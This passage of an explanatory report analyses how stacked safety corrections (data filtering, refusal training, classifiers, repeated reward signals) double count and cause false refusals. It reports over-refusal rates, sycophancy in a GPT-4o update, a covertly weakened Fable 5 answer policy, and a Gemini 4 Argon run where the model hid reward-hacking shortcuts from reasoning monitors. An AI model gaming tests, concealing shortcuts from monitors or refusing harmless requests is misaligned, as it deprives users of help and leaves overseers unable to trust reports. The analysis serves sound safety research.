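The researchers suggest that refusal training is easier after token removal because the model only has to separate words it has learned from words it hasn't. Document filtering makes that difference less clear, since medical words remain in documents that are mostly about other subjects. This may be why refusal training generalised worse after document filtering, although they didn't test that explanation.

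Separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones also gives developers only coarse control. Simple classifiers fitted to the filtered models' activations could distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. If a developer removed most virology and then trained the model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses, the model might have little basis for treating a question about vaccines differently. The experiment couldn't test this, because every medical question in it called for a refusal.

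### Evidence that filtering makes later training harder

A common objection to filtering is that a model needs to recognise harmful material to avoid producing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of test prompts.

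| Later correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Preference training here means direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

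If leaving out the 4chan text counts as a perfect filter, filtering alone lowered toxicity by 8 points and preference training alone lowered it by 22. Both together lowered it by only 11. The combination did worse than preference training alone, as often happens with double counting, but for a different reason. The filter had made preference training less effective, so the model ended up too toxic. A developer who responded by adding more refusal examples might cause false refusals.

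Li and colleagues attribute the result to clearer internal representations. Models that had seen more toxic text separated it better from other text, which made toxicity easier to reduce in later training. But with preference training, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% to 15% of the data, and it rose again at 20%. Strong steering also damaged general language prediction more in the model that had seen 4chan. The experiment measured toxicity, not refusals, and toxicity is much more concentrated in 4chan text than in the text that an ordinary filter would miss.

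Maini and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested models on harmful requests. They gave every model the same safety fine-tuning, then trained it on maths problems, which weakens the safety training. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on documents with the safest score complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the less safe documents, with explanations of the harm, lowered this to 33.6%. Adding refusal dialogues made from the most harmful documents lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons on why such content is harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

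Their filter was strict. In a different collection of web text, Minder and colleagues found that 77% of documents received the safest score, so a filter that kept only those documents would discard almost a quarter of the collection. Some of the rise to 43.8% could come from removing ordinary text. Each later addition was also made on top of the earlier ones, and no model combined unfiltered text with refusal dialogues, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the dialogues from their interaction with the filter.

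### Knowledge and tendencies

To reconcile these results with their own, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, such as how to alter a virus. It works less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can display without knowing any rare facts. Removing examples of a tendency may leave the model able to behave badly but less able to recognise that it is doing so.

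The token-filtering results fit this account. A model that has never read medical terms can detect them as unfamiliar, but one that has never read 4chan still knows most of the words used there, and a post's toxicity comes from how it combines them. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from Maini and colleagues' project and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks.

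The distinction is still a hypothesis. The experiments differ in model size, filter type and later training, and none tested the same treatment on both a body of knowledge and a tendency. Still, it gives developers a reasonable starting guess that filtering out weapons chemistry will probably help refusal training and filtering out harassment may hinder it.

### When the two steps complement each other

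O'Brien and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for combining a filter with a later safeguard. They used circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text while preserving them on harmless text. The filter and circuit-breaking failed under different conditions. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking but didn't restore the filtered model's missing knowledge. When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered model could use it, whereas models with circuit-breaking resisted doing so.

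Models with both safeguards withstood more types of attack than models with either one alone, although none withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt. Performance on other tests stayed about the same. The models had no training as chat assistants, and the researchers tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. The results support combining the safeguards against misuse, but they don't measure whether combining them increases false refusals.

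O'Brien and colleagues tried another correction aimed at the same knowledge by mixing documents containing false biology into the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

### When they double count

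Combining filtering with refusal training is most likely to cause double counting when the filter removes harmless answers to requests similar to the refused ones and developers choose the number of refusal examples based on unfiltered data. The risk is lower if the filter removes only harmful answers, or if developers choose the number of refusal examples after filtering and include matched harmless examples.

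SafeLM, the final model from Maini and colleagues, may be an example of double counting. They put refusal dialogues into pretraining and then used refusals for about 10% of fine-tuning. They found no extra false refusals on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive topics, although they mention a modest tradeoff in their introduction. Minder and colleagues later found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for their own models of the same size. When they replaced SafeLM's fine-tuning with their own and left its pretraining unchanged, the rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often.

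The refusals in the pretraining data can't account for the whole 33.2%, since most of the excess disappeared while they were still there. The original fine-tuning may have been too strong by itself, or too strong only for a model that had already learned to refuse. To find out which, researchers would need to apply the original fine-tuning to a model without refusals in its pretraining data and count false refusals in both models.

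Whenever developers improve a filter, they face the same choice between updating their refusal data and reusing it. Reflection AI plans to add filters for individual harms. If it then repeats its rounds of testing on the newly filtered model, it can adjust the refusal data to reflect what the filters changed. Reusing the old data would mean correcting for the behaviour of a model it no longer trains.

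## Safety classifiers added to a model that already refuses

Filtering and refusal training change the model itself, but a safety classifier runs outside it and usually has no information about how the model would respond to a request. Testing the classifier separately therefore overstates its benefit, because the harmful requests it stops include some that the model would have refused anyway. Most of its false alarms, however, block harmless requests that the model would have answered.

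The arithmetic of this imbalance is derived rather than measured. The measurements come from a test of seven safeguards on a small open model, an experiment on models that read images, and figures that Anthropic and outside testers published about one commercial model, Claude Fable 5.

### How false refusals combine

A request gets an answer only if both layers let it through. Let a be the share of harmless requests that the model refuses and b the share that the classifier blocks. If the two make their mistakes independently, then

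false refusals = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

With any amount of overlap, the total is a + b minus the share that both layers stop.

Suppose the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 1%. The total share refused or blocked is 2.98% if their errors are independent, 2% if the model would have refused everything the classifier wrongly blocks, and 3% if they never err on the same request. At rates this low, the total under independence is close to the sum of the two rates. Overlap matters more on ambiguous topics. If the rates there are 20% and 30%, the total could be from 30% to 50%, and would be 44% under independence.

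A safety classifier and a model that already refuses will probably block some of the same harmless requests. Refusal training makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a classifier trained on similar examples will tend to flag them too.

### The base rate behind the first layer

The model's own refusals also change the mix of requests on which the classifier can make a difference. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful. The model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, and the classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones.

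| | Classifier alone | Behind the model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests left to catch | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmless requests left to block by mistake | 99,000 | 97,020 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 45 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 990 | 970 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 48% | 4% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. A larger share of its blocks are mistakes in the second because the model has already refused most of the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones.

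Many classifiers screen a request before the model sees it. The classifier's log would then show 1,890 blocks, 48% of them correct, with no sign that the model would have refused 855 of the 900 harmful requests anyway. Adding the classifier would still stop only 45 more harmful requests and block 970 more harmless ones.

The model lets through 5% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones, so the odds of harm are 19.6 times lower among the requests it answers than among all requests. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated on all traffic and gives a request a score of 0.5. If the model would answer that request, the true chance of harm is about 5%. A team that wanted to block such requests at a 50% chance of harm would need a threshold of 0.95. If the team sets the threshold at 0.5, it double counts by correcting for harm that the model's refusals already prevent.

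These figures assume that the classifier's decisions are independent of the model's, both among harmful requests and among harmless ones. Real layers probably depart from this in two ways. Harmful requests that get past the model may also be harder for the classifier to catch. If it caught only half of them, 2.5% of its additional blocks would be correct. The model and the classifier may also wrongly block some of the same harmless requests. If the model already refused half of the harmless requests that the classifier flags, the share of additional blocks that are correct would rise to 8%.

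### Judging the answer instead of the request

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, blame this arrangement for many false refusals. Most of the guards they compared classify the request without accounting for whether the model would respond safely, for instance by refusing or giving a warning. Their alternative, OutGuard, uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be harmful.

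Li and Zhan tested an existing guard called LoD on two models that accept images as well as text, then retrained it with labels describing the model's response. On Qwen 3.5, the original guard blocked 64% of cases in which the model's own response was safe. Retraining cut this to 13%, while misses rose from zero to 0.3%. On LLaVA 1.6, wrongful blocks fell from 63% to 11%, but misses rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. The new training data came from the same sources as the test data, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the avoided blocks also mattered little to users, since the model would have refused those requests itself.

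Predicting how the model will respond doesn't help much if the guard misclassifies harmless requests. The existing guards blocked between 74% and 100% of the safe prompts in XSTest when these were paired with generated images. OutGuard still blocked 58% on one model and 63% on the other.

Another remedy is to block only what two detectors both flag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes such a design for cybersecurity. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The language model then decides whether to block it, taking the probe's output into account.

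Suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the second classifier independently flags 10%. If either can block alone, they block 14.5% of harmless requests. If both must agree, they block 0.5%, but a harmful request gets through when either one misses it. If each independently catches 95% of harmful requests, together they catch 99.75% when either can block and about 90% when both must agree.

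### Seven layers measured on harmless prompts

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured false refusals for seven safeguards separately and then together. The experiments used Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with 100 harmless prompts written to match a benchmark's harmful ones and 400 prompts from OR-Bench. A prompt counted as falsely refused if a safeguard blocked it or the model declined to answer.

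| | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| With either of two text filters | 8% | 16% |
| With a probe on an early layer | 15% | 17% |
| With a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 20% | 31% |
| With a probe on a middle layer | 26% | 25% |
| With a guard model | 26% | 35% |
| With a system prompt that encourages refusal | 39% | 86% |
| Prompts refused in at least one of these tests | 60% | 90% |
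| Expected if the seven rates were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven safeguards together | 83% | 99.5% |

Each safeguard's figure already includes the model's own refusals. Adding the seven figures for the matched prompts therefore counts the model's 8% refusal rate seven times and gives an impossible total of 142%. The two text filters blocked none of these prompts, so the 8% listed for each consists entirely of the model's refusals.

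The 81% expected under independence has the same flaw, because it treats the model's 8% refusal rate as seven separate chances of a refusal. Counting that 8% once means dividing each safeguard's pass rate by the model's pass rate of 0.92, multiplying the results together, and multiplying that product by 0.92. This lowers the expected total from 81% to 68%, and from 97% to about 92% for OR-Bench. The correction assumes that no safeguard made the model answer a prompt it would otherwise have refused.

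Comparing 60% with the corrected expectation of 68% suggests that the safeguards overlap modestly. Comparing it with the uncorrected 81% makes the overlap look heavy, mostly because every figure includes the model's own refusals. The assembled system's 83% is 15 points above the corrected expectation, compared with 2 points above the uncorrected one.

The union formula fails here because the safeguards changed each other's behaviour. Together they refused every prompt that any of them had refused separately, plus 23 that none had. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the system prompt and the vote, which change what the model generates instead of only blocking requests. The probes then read activations that those two safeguards have changed. Removing the guard model lowered false refusals only from 83% to 82%, although adding it to the bare model had raised them from 8% to 26%.

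The two probes show both extremes of overlap with the model's own refusals. The middle-layer probe blocked 26 of the matched prompts, and the probe and model together also stopped 26, so the probe must have blocked all eight prompts that the model would have refused. The early-layer probe blocked 7, and together with the model it stopped 15, so it blocked none of those eight.

Both probes had thresholds meant to block 1% of a separate set of general instructions. The middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the matched prompts, so a threshold set on general instructions can block far more requests on sensitive subjects than intended. A team that used 1% as the classifier's false-alarm rate in the union formula would greatly underestimate the total.

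Like other results on prompts of this kind, these percentages don't describe ordinary use, and the model is old and small. Llama-2 alone refused half of the matched prompts, and a repeat on that model was uninformative because the full set of safeguards refused every harmless prompt.

### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced AI. The classifiers work alongside trained refusals and later analysis of misuse. When a request triggers a classifier, Anthropic's apps send it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The API refuses such requests by default.

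The model itself rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, which covered its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias. Most of the added caution therefore seems to have come from the classifiers, though the tests did not cover advanced biology or hacking.

Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It reasoned that a classifier that lets through only clearly safe requests is less likely to miss a dangerous one. It also expected that many attempts to get around the classifiers would reach only the harmless requests in the margin.

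At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It preferred to release the model early with overly broad safeguards and narrow them afterwards. The 5% includes correct blocks and counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests, so it is not a false refusal rate.

Anthropic tightened one classifier before it loosened others. After outside researchers found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, the company announced a new classifier on 30 June that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

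According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. This suggests how safety margins can grow. If a developer treats every intrusion into the margin as a failure to be fixed, it has to protect the margin itself, and doing so reliably means blocking harmless requests even further from the danger.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic narrowed its classifier after launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it on new data. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable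 5 now receives most questions about symptoms and lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

If traffic was otherwise the same, the new classifier allows at least 85 of every 100 biology requests that the old one rerouted. That was a large restriction, but Anthropic had announced it in advance and given its reasons. The case therefore shows how much stacked caution can restrict use when a company chooses it, and is not evidence of a hidden error. The figures also don't show how many of the rerouted requests Fable 5 would have refused by itself, which we would need to know to measure the overlap between layers.

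When Fable 5.1 followed in September, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider margin because the model was better at hacking. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. One company founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

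### Applying a margin twice

Developers who add a margin deliberately can still double count it by accident, because they can both write it into the rules for labelling training data and lower the classifier's threshold.

Suppose a company wants to block any request with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, so its policy team tells reviewers to label all such requests as violations. The classifier's score is then the probability that a request is a violation. If the engineers who run the classifier also want a margin and block at a score of 0.1, they will block requests with a 10% chance of being violations. Since the mildest violations have a 10% chance of being harmful, the system could block requests with only about a 1% chance of harm.

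Anthropic's descriptions don't suggest that this happened with Fable 5. But the example shows why an auditor needs the labelling rules as well as the threshold to work out how large a margin is.

### A restriction that users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards was initially invisible to users. If they asked about developing frontier AI, such as building the systems used to train large models, they would get a deliberately weaker answer with no notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which described interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests.

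Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. The company reversed the policy by the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it revised the system card to say that these requests would go to an Opus model, as with the other classifiers.

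The episode matters to an auditor because every measurement discussed so far depends on seeing when a layer acts. A weakened answer isn't counted as a refusal or a fallback. If a hidden layer had overlapped with another correction, outsiders would have noticed only that the model seemed worse at some tasks.

### What fallbacks did to outside scores

Fable 5's fallbacks to another model made it hard for outside testers to say which model they had measured. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and included the replacement answers in the score. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model often refused questions related to biology and cybersecurity, so Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused.

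*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, compares those results with scores that count every refusal as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the September model, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallbacks.

| Model and test | With fallback answers | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall Vals Index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
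| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a computer's command line) | 85.0% | 79.0% |

The drop on GPQA Diamond means that Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on another test, Agents' Last Exam. The two tests consist of exam questions and work tasks, not attempts to cause harm.

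The overall index hardly changed, so a team that watched only that score would have missed the effect on science. The results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions, because a classifier that reacts to a topic will trigger much more often on a science exam than in ordinary use. The exam may predict how often a biologist would trigger the classifier better than Anthropic's figure does.

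### When a second layer is worth its cost

A classifier can be a good safeguard even if only 4% of the requests it blocks are harmful. In the worked example, adding the classifier cut the number of harmful requests that got through from 50 to 5. It blocked about 22 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. That ratio would be unacceptable for mild insults but very good for help with a biological weapon. Wrongly blocking a harmless request also does less harm if the request goes to a capable substitute instead of being refused, which justifies more caution. The harm done by each kind of error should determine the threshold.

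The case for adding a classifier is stronger against people determined to misuse the model, because they can try repeatedly. If the model alone lets through 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. If adding the classifier reduces the rate to 0.5%, the chance falls to 9.5%. People who need more attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the pattern and close their accounts. And if a flaw in the model's refusals affected every user at once, a separate classifier would be the only thing preventing harm until the developer fixed the flaw.

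All of this depends on the layers failing on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that advice to stack safeguards usually takes this for granted, and express the condition with a standard formula. If the layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

The table applies this to a model that misses 5% and a classifier that misses 10%.

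| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 1,000 harmful requests | Extra requests caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.69, the highest possible at these rates | 50 | 0 |

In the last row, the classifier still catches 90% of harmful requests when tested alone, but adds no protection. Even a moderate correlation nearly halves the benefit, while the number of blocked harmless requests stays at 970 in every row.

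Layers that use different kinds of mechanisms can still fail in the same cases, so developers have to test whether they do. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pretraining filter and circuit-breaking and found that they failed under different conditions. Developers can also try to reduce the overlap by training the classifier on harmful requests that the model answered.

Developers want the layers' errors on harmless requests to overlap, so Alotaibi and Ahmed consider distinctive judgements a drawback in a safeguard for these requests. Two layers chosen because they judge harm differently may well disagree about harmless requests too, so a developer needs to measure how much their errors overlap separately for harmful and harmless requests.

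## Reward signals that enter training more than once

Separate corrections, such as a safety classifier and a model's own refusals, can overlap, and so can repeated uses of a single reward. Developers can apply the same preference when they score answers during reinforcement learning, choose which of the model's answers to reuse as fine-tuning data, and pick the best of several candidates to show a user. Each use makes the preferred kind of answer more common, and the next use starts from that higher share.

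The combined effect can be derived for idealised training, but no company has published a measurement of it in a product. OpenAI and Google have described three relevant cases in their own models. One resembles double counting, and the other two are related failures that need different fixes.

### How the exponents add

Suppose developers train a model with reward r and KL penalty β₁. They then train the result again with the same reward and a penalty of β₂, this time measuring drift from the model that the first stage produced. At the KL-penalised optimum, each stage multiplies the probability of an answer by an exponential of its reward:

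π₁ ∝ π_ref × exp(r ÷ β₁)

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r ÷ β₂) = π_ref × exp(r ÷ β₁ + r ÷ β₂)

A single stage would produce the same final model with a penalty of β₁β₂ ÷ (β₁ + β₂), which is smaller than both β₁ and β₂.

For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers contain some verbal habit, and the reward model scores those answers 0.2 higher than the rest. Used alone, a training stage with a penalty of 0.1 raises the share to 6.9%, and one with a penalty of 0.2 raises it to 2.7%. Run one after the other, the two stages raise it to 17%, the same as a single stage with a penalty of 0.067.

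The distance from the original model grows even faster. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first stage ends 12.5 nats from its starting point and the second ends 3.1 nats from its own, but the final model is 28 nats from the original.

All this depends on the second stage using a new reference model. If that stage still measures drift from the original model, its optimum is π_ref × exp(r ÷ β₂) wherever training starts, so in the example it would reduce the habit from 6.9% to 2.7%. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice between a fixed and a moving reference as a separate setting.

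Engineers who tune the penalty with a moving reference consider larger values. For one small model, Ackermann and colleagues searched penalties from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with periodic resets. A run of 1,500 steps with a reset every 200 has seven or eight phases, so the larger penalties correspond to roughly 0.03 to 0.05 when measured against the original model.

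Two rewards can cause double counting even if they only partly overlap. If one scores helpfulness and the other scores personality, but both favour a playful tone, the exponents for playfulness add while the rest of each reward counts once. The same happens within a single stage when developers combine overlapping rewards in a weighted sum. The training records would list two rewards with different names and purposes, without showing the overlap.

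Errors in the reward add up in the same way, but retraining the reward model between rounds can reduce the buildup. With one fixed reward, k rounds multiply both the real preference and the reward model's mistakes by k. If each round used a new reward model with independent mistakes, the preference would still grow by a factor of k, but the mistakes would grow only by about √k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds, with a stronger reward model serving as the ground truth. Overoptimisation diminished from round to round as the reward models improved, though the gains levelled off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model, which also prevents the exponents from adding, was the most robust option but left less room to optimise.

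### Reusing selected answers

Choosing which answers to fine-tune on is a form of reward training, even though the fine-tuning uses no explicit reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model generates K candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so better candidates are more likely to be picked. With many candidates and a model that fits its data perfectly, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, up to a constant. After t rounds, the model matches one trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model.

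On this scale a single round has a small effect, since reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as ten rounds. But a program that always takes the highest-scoring candidate selects much more sharply than a person who sometimes picks the second best. Even then, choosing one of K candidates can multiply an answer's probability by at most K.

The table continues the verbal habit example under two assumptions: the candidates are otherwise equally good, so the program picks one with the habit whenever there is one, and the fine-tuned model reproduces its data exactly.

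| Where the preference acts | Answers with the habit |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning only (penalty of 0.1) | 6.9% |
| Choosing the best of 4 for fine-tuning only | 3.9% |
| Choosing the best of 4 for the user only | 3.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning data | 25% |
| All three | 68% |

Someone who measured each use separately and added the increases would expect 13%. Real answers differ in many other ways, so a small preference would decide fewer choices and the true total would be lower.

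Ferbach and colleagues also proved that if the loop continues, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. Mixing original data into every round prevents this by keeping the model within a bounded distance of that data. In small experiments on CIFAR-10 images, retraining on selected outputs amplified the reward's biases. The theory doesn't depend on whether the outputs are images or text, but the researchers didn't test a language model or combine the loop with reinforcement learning.

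### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that probably entered training by two of these routes. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option, "Nerdy", was meant to be playful and wise. OpenAI trained the model for this personality with a dedicated reward, which unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

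The company first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

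The increase was larger after GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced most mentions of "goblin" to the Nerdy personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which accounts for some of the difference. To look for a cause in training, staff compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model wrote during reinforcement learning with its other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

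The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of the word rose by nearly the same proportion during training with and without them. Because the word is rare, this means that training added about the same amount to its log-odds in both conditions.

The preference then entered training a second time, through the model's own answers. According to OpenAI, the reward made creature words more common in the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning on some of those answers made the next model even more likely to use such words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

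OpenAI measured the reward's bias and the spread to other conditions, but it did not publish how much the reused data added. Measuring that would require training a model on the same data without the creature examples. The case supports the idea that a preference can accumulate across stages, but it doesn't confirm that the exponents add as they do in the derivation. The preference for goblins was also an accidental part of a deliberate preference, not an intended correction, so "double counting" may not be the right name for what happened.

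### Four fixes for one habit

OpenAI responded with four corrections:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026.
- It removed the reward that favoured creature words.
- It filtered examples with creature words out of the training data.
- It added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

*ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in The Decoder, quotes the model's instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

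OpenAI attributes a drop in mentions by one version of GPT-5.4 to the first fix. If former Nerdy users got ordinary responses instead, and the rate of mentions in ordinary responses stayed the same, retiring the personality would have cut mentions by about two-thirds. The company did not publish separate effects for the other three fixes.

These fixes could also double count. The instruction in Codex compensates for a model whose training included the creature examples. A later model trained without the reward and on filtered data may not need the instruction, but developers could easily forget to remove it from the system prompt, and it would then suppress a habit the model no longer has. The filter also needs care, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Mentioning goblins too rarely would hardly matter, but developers use the same kinds of fixes for more serious habits.

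### Opposing signals in GPT-4o

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also came from several influences that combined in training, but these worked against an existing correction. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the final behaviour. According to the company's early assessment, changes that had each looked beneficial on their own combined to weaken the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was a new signal based on users' ratings, which sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

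Changes that each pass their own test can together cancel the primary reward signal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers before reinforcement learning, the primary signal scores flattery 0.3 lower than other answers, and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1. Training then cuts flattery to 1.2%. Now suppose three changes each raise the relative score of flattery by 0.1. One change alone raises the share of flattering answers to 3.3%, an increase that a test might easily miss. All three together cancel the primary signal and return the share to 20%.

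The exponents add here as they do in double counting, but with opposite signs, so the correction ends up too weak instead of too strong. A team that finds a double count should shrink one of the corrections, but a team in OpenAI's position needs to restore the weight of the diluted signal or remove what diluted it. Doing both at full strength could create a double count and produce a model that contradicts users who are right.

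OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, then withdrew the update. The withdrawal removed all the changes at once, so no one could tell from it which change mattered most. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates them.

Less obviously, OpenAI also used user approval in both training and testing. The ratings behind the new reward were among the measures in the user trial that helped persuade OpenAI to launch. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well on them, so the good result was weaker evidence than the same result from a model trained without them.

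### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google described a more direct version of this problem when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to pass a coding test without solving the task. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty meant to discourage such shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

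Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google analysed to estimate how training affected the reasoning. During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

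If the features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts, these figures imply roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently rose from 11 to 46, while the number the model discussed fell from 89 to 80. An auditor who relied only on the vocabulary, and assumed that shortcuts had fallen by the same 61%, would expect 39 instead of 126.

A correction that also changes the evidence is hard to notice because a monitor can see only a product:

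shortcuts detected = shortcuts taken × share that the reasoning reveals

A penalty on behaviour is supposed to lower the first factor, but a penalty on the reasoning can lower the second, and the monitor's count falls either way. Most of the double counts described so far leave a surplus that the right test can find, such as refusals of harmless requests. Here the error removes the evidence that would reveal it, so the penalty looks more successful the more strongly it acts on the reasoning. A team that trusted the count might keep the penalty, or relax another safeguard that the penalty seemed to make unnecessary.

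Data reuse could make this worse. Suppose the team builds its next fine-tuning set from the model's answers and discards any whose reasoning mentions a shortcut. Of the 126 shortcuts, a perfect filter would remove the 80 that the model discussed, and the next model would learn from the 46 that it didn't. This is an inference from Google's figures, and nothing suggests that Google filtered data in this way.

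Google could see the change because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparable run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning directly caused the decline, although it comes from only one pair of runs. In the goblin case, the Nerdy reward changed answers in conditions where it never applied, so a penalty on answers alone might also affect the reasoning. That apparently did not happen in Google's comparison run.

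## Finding double counting in records, scores and logs

Many double counts leave evidence in material developers already keep, so an auditor can look for them without retraining anything. The auditor can list the settings of every correction, test a classifier's scores against labelled traffic, and check the logs to see which corrections had an effect.

Medical researchers have measured how the score test responds to one correction for class imbalance. Its response to two corrections, and most of the signs of double counting in logs, are derived rather than measured.

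### An inventory of corrections

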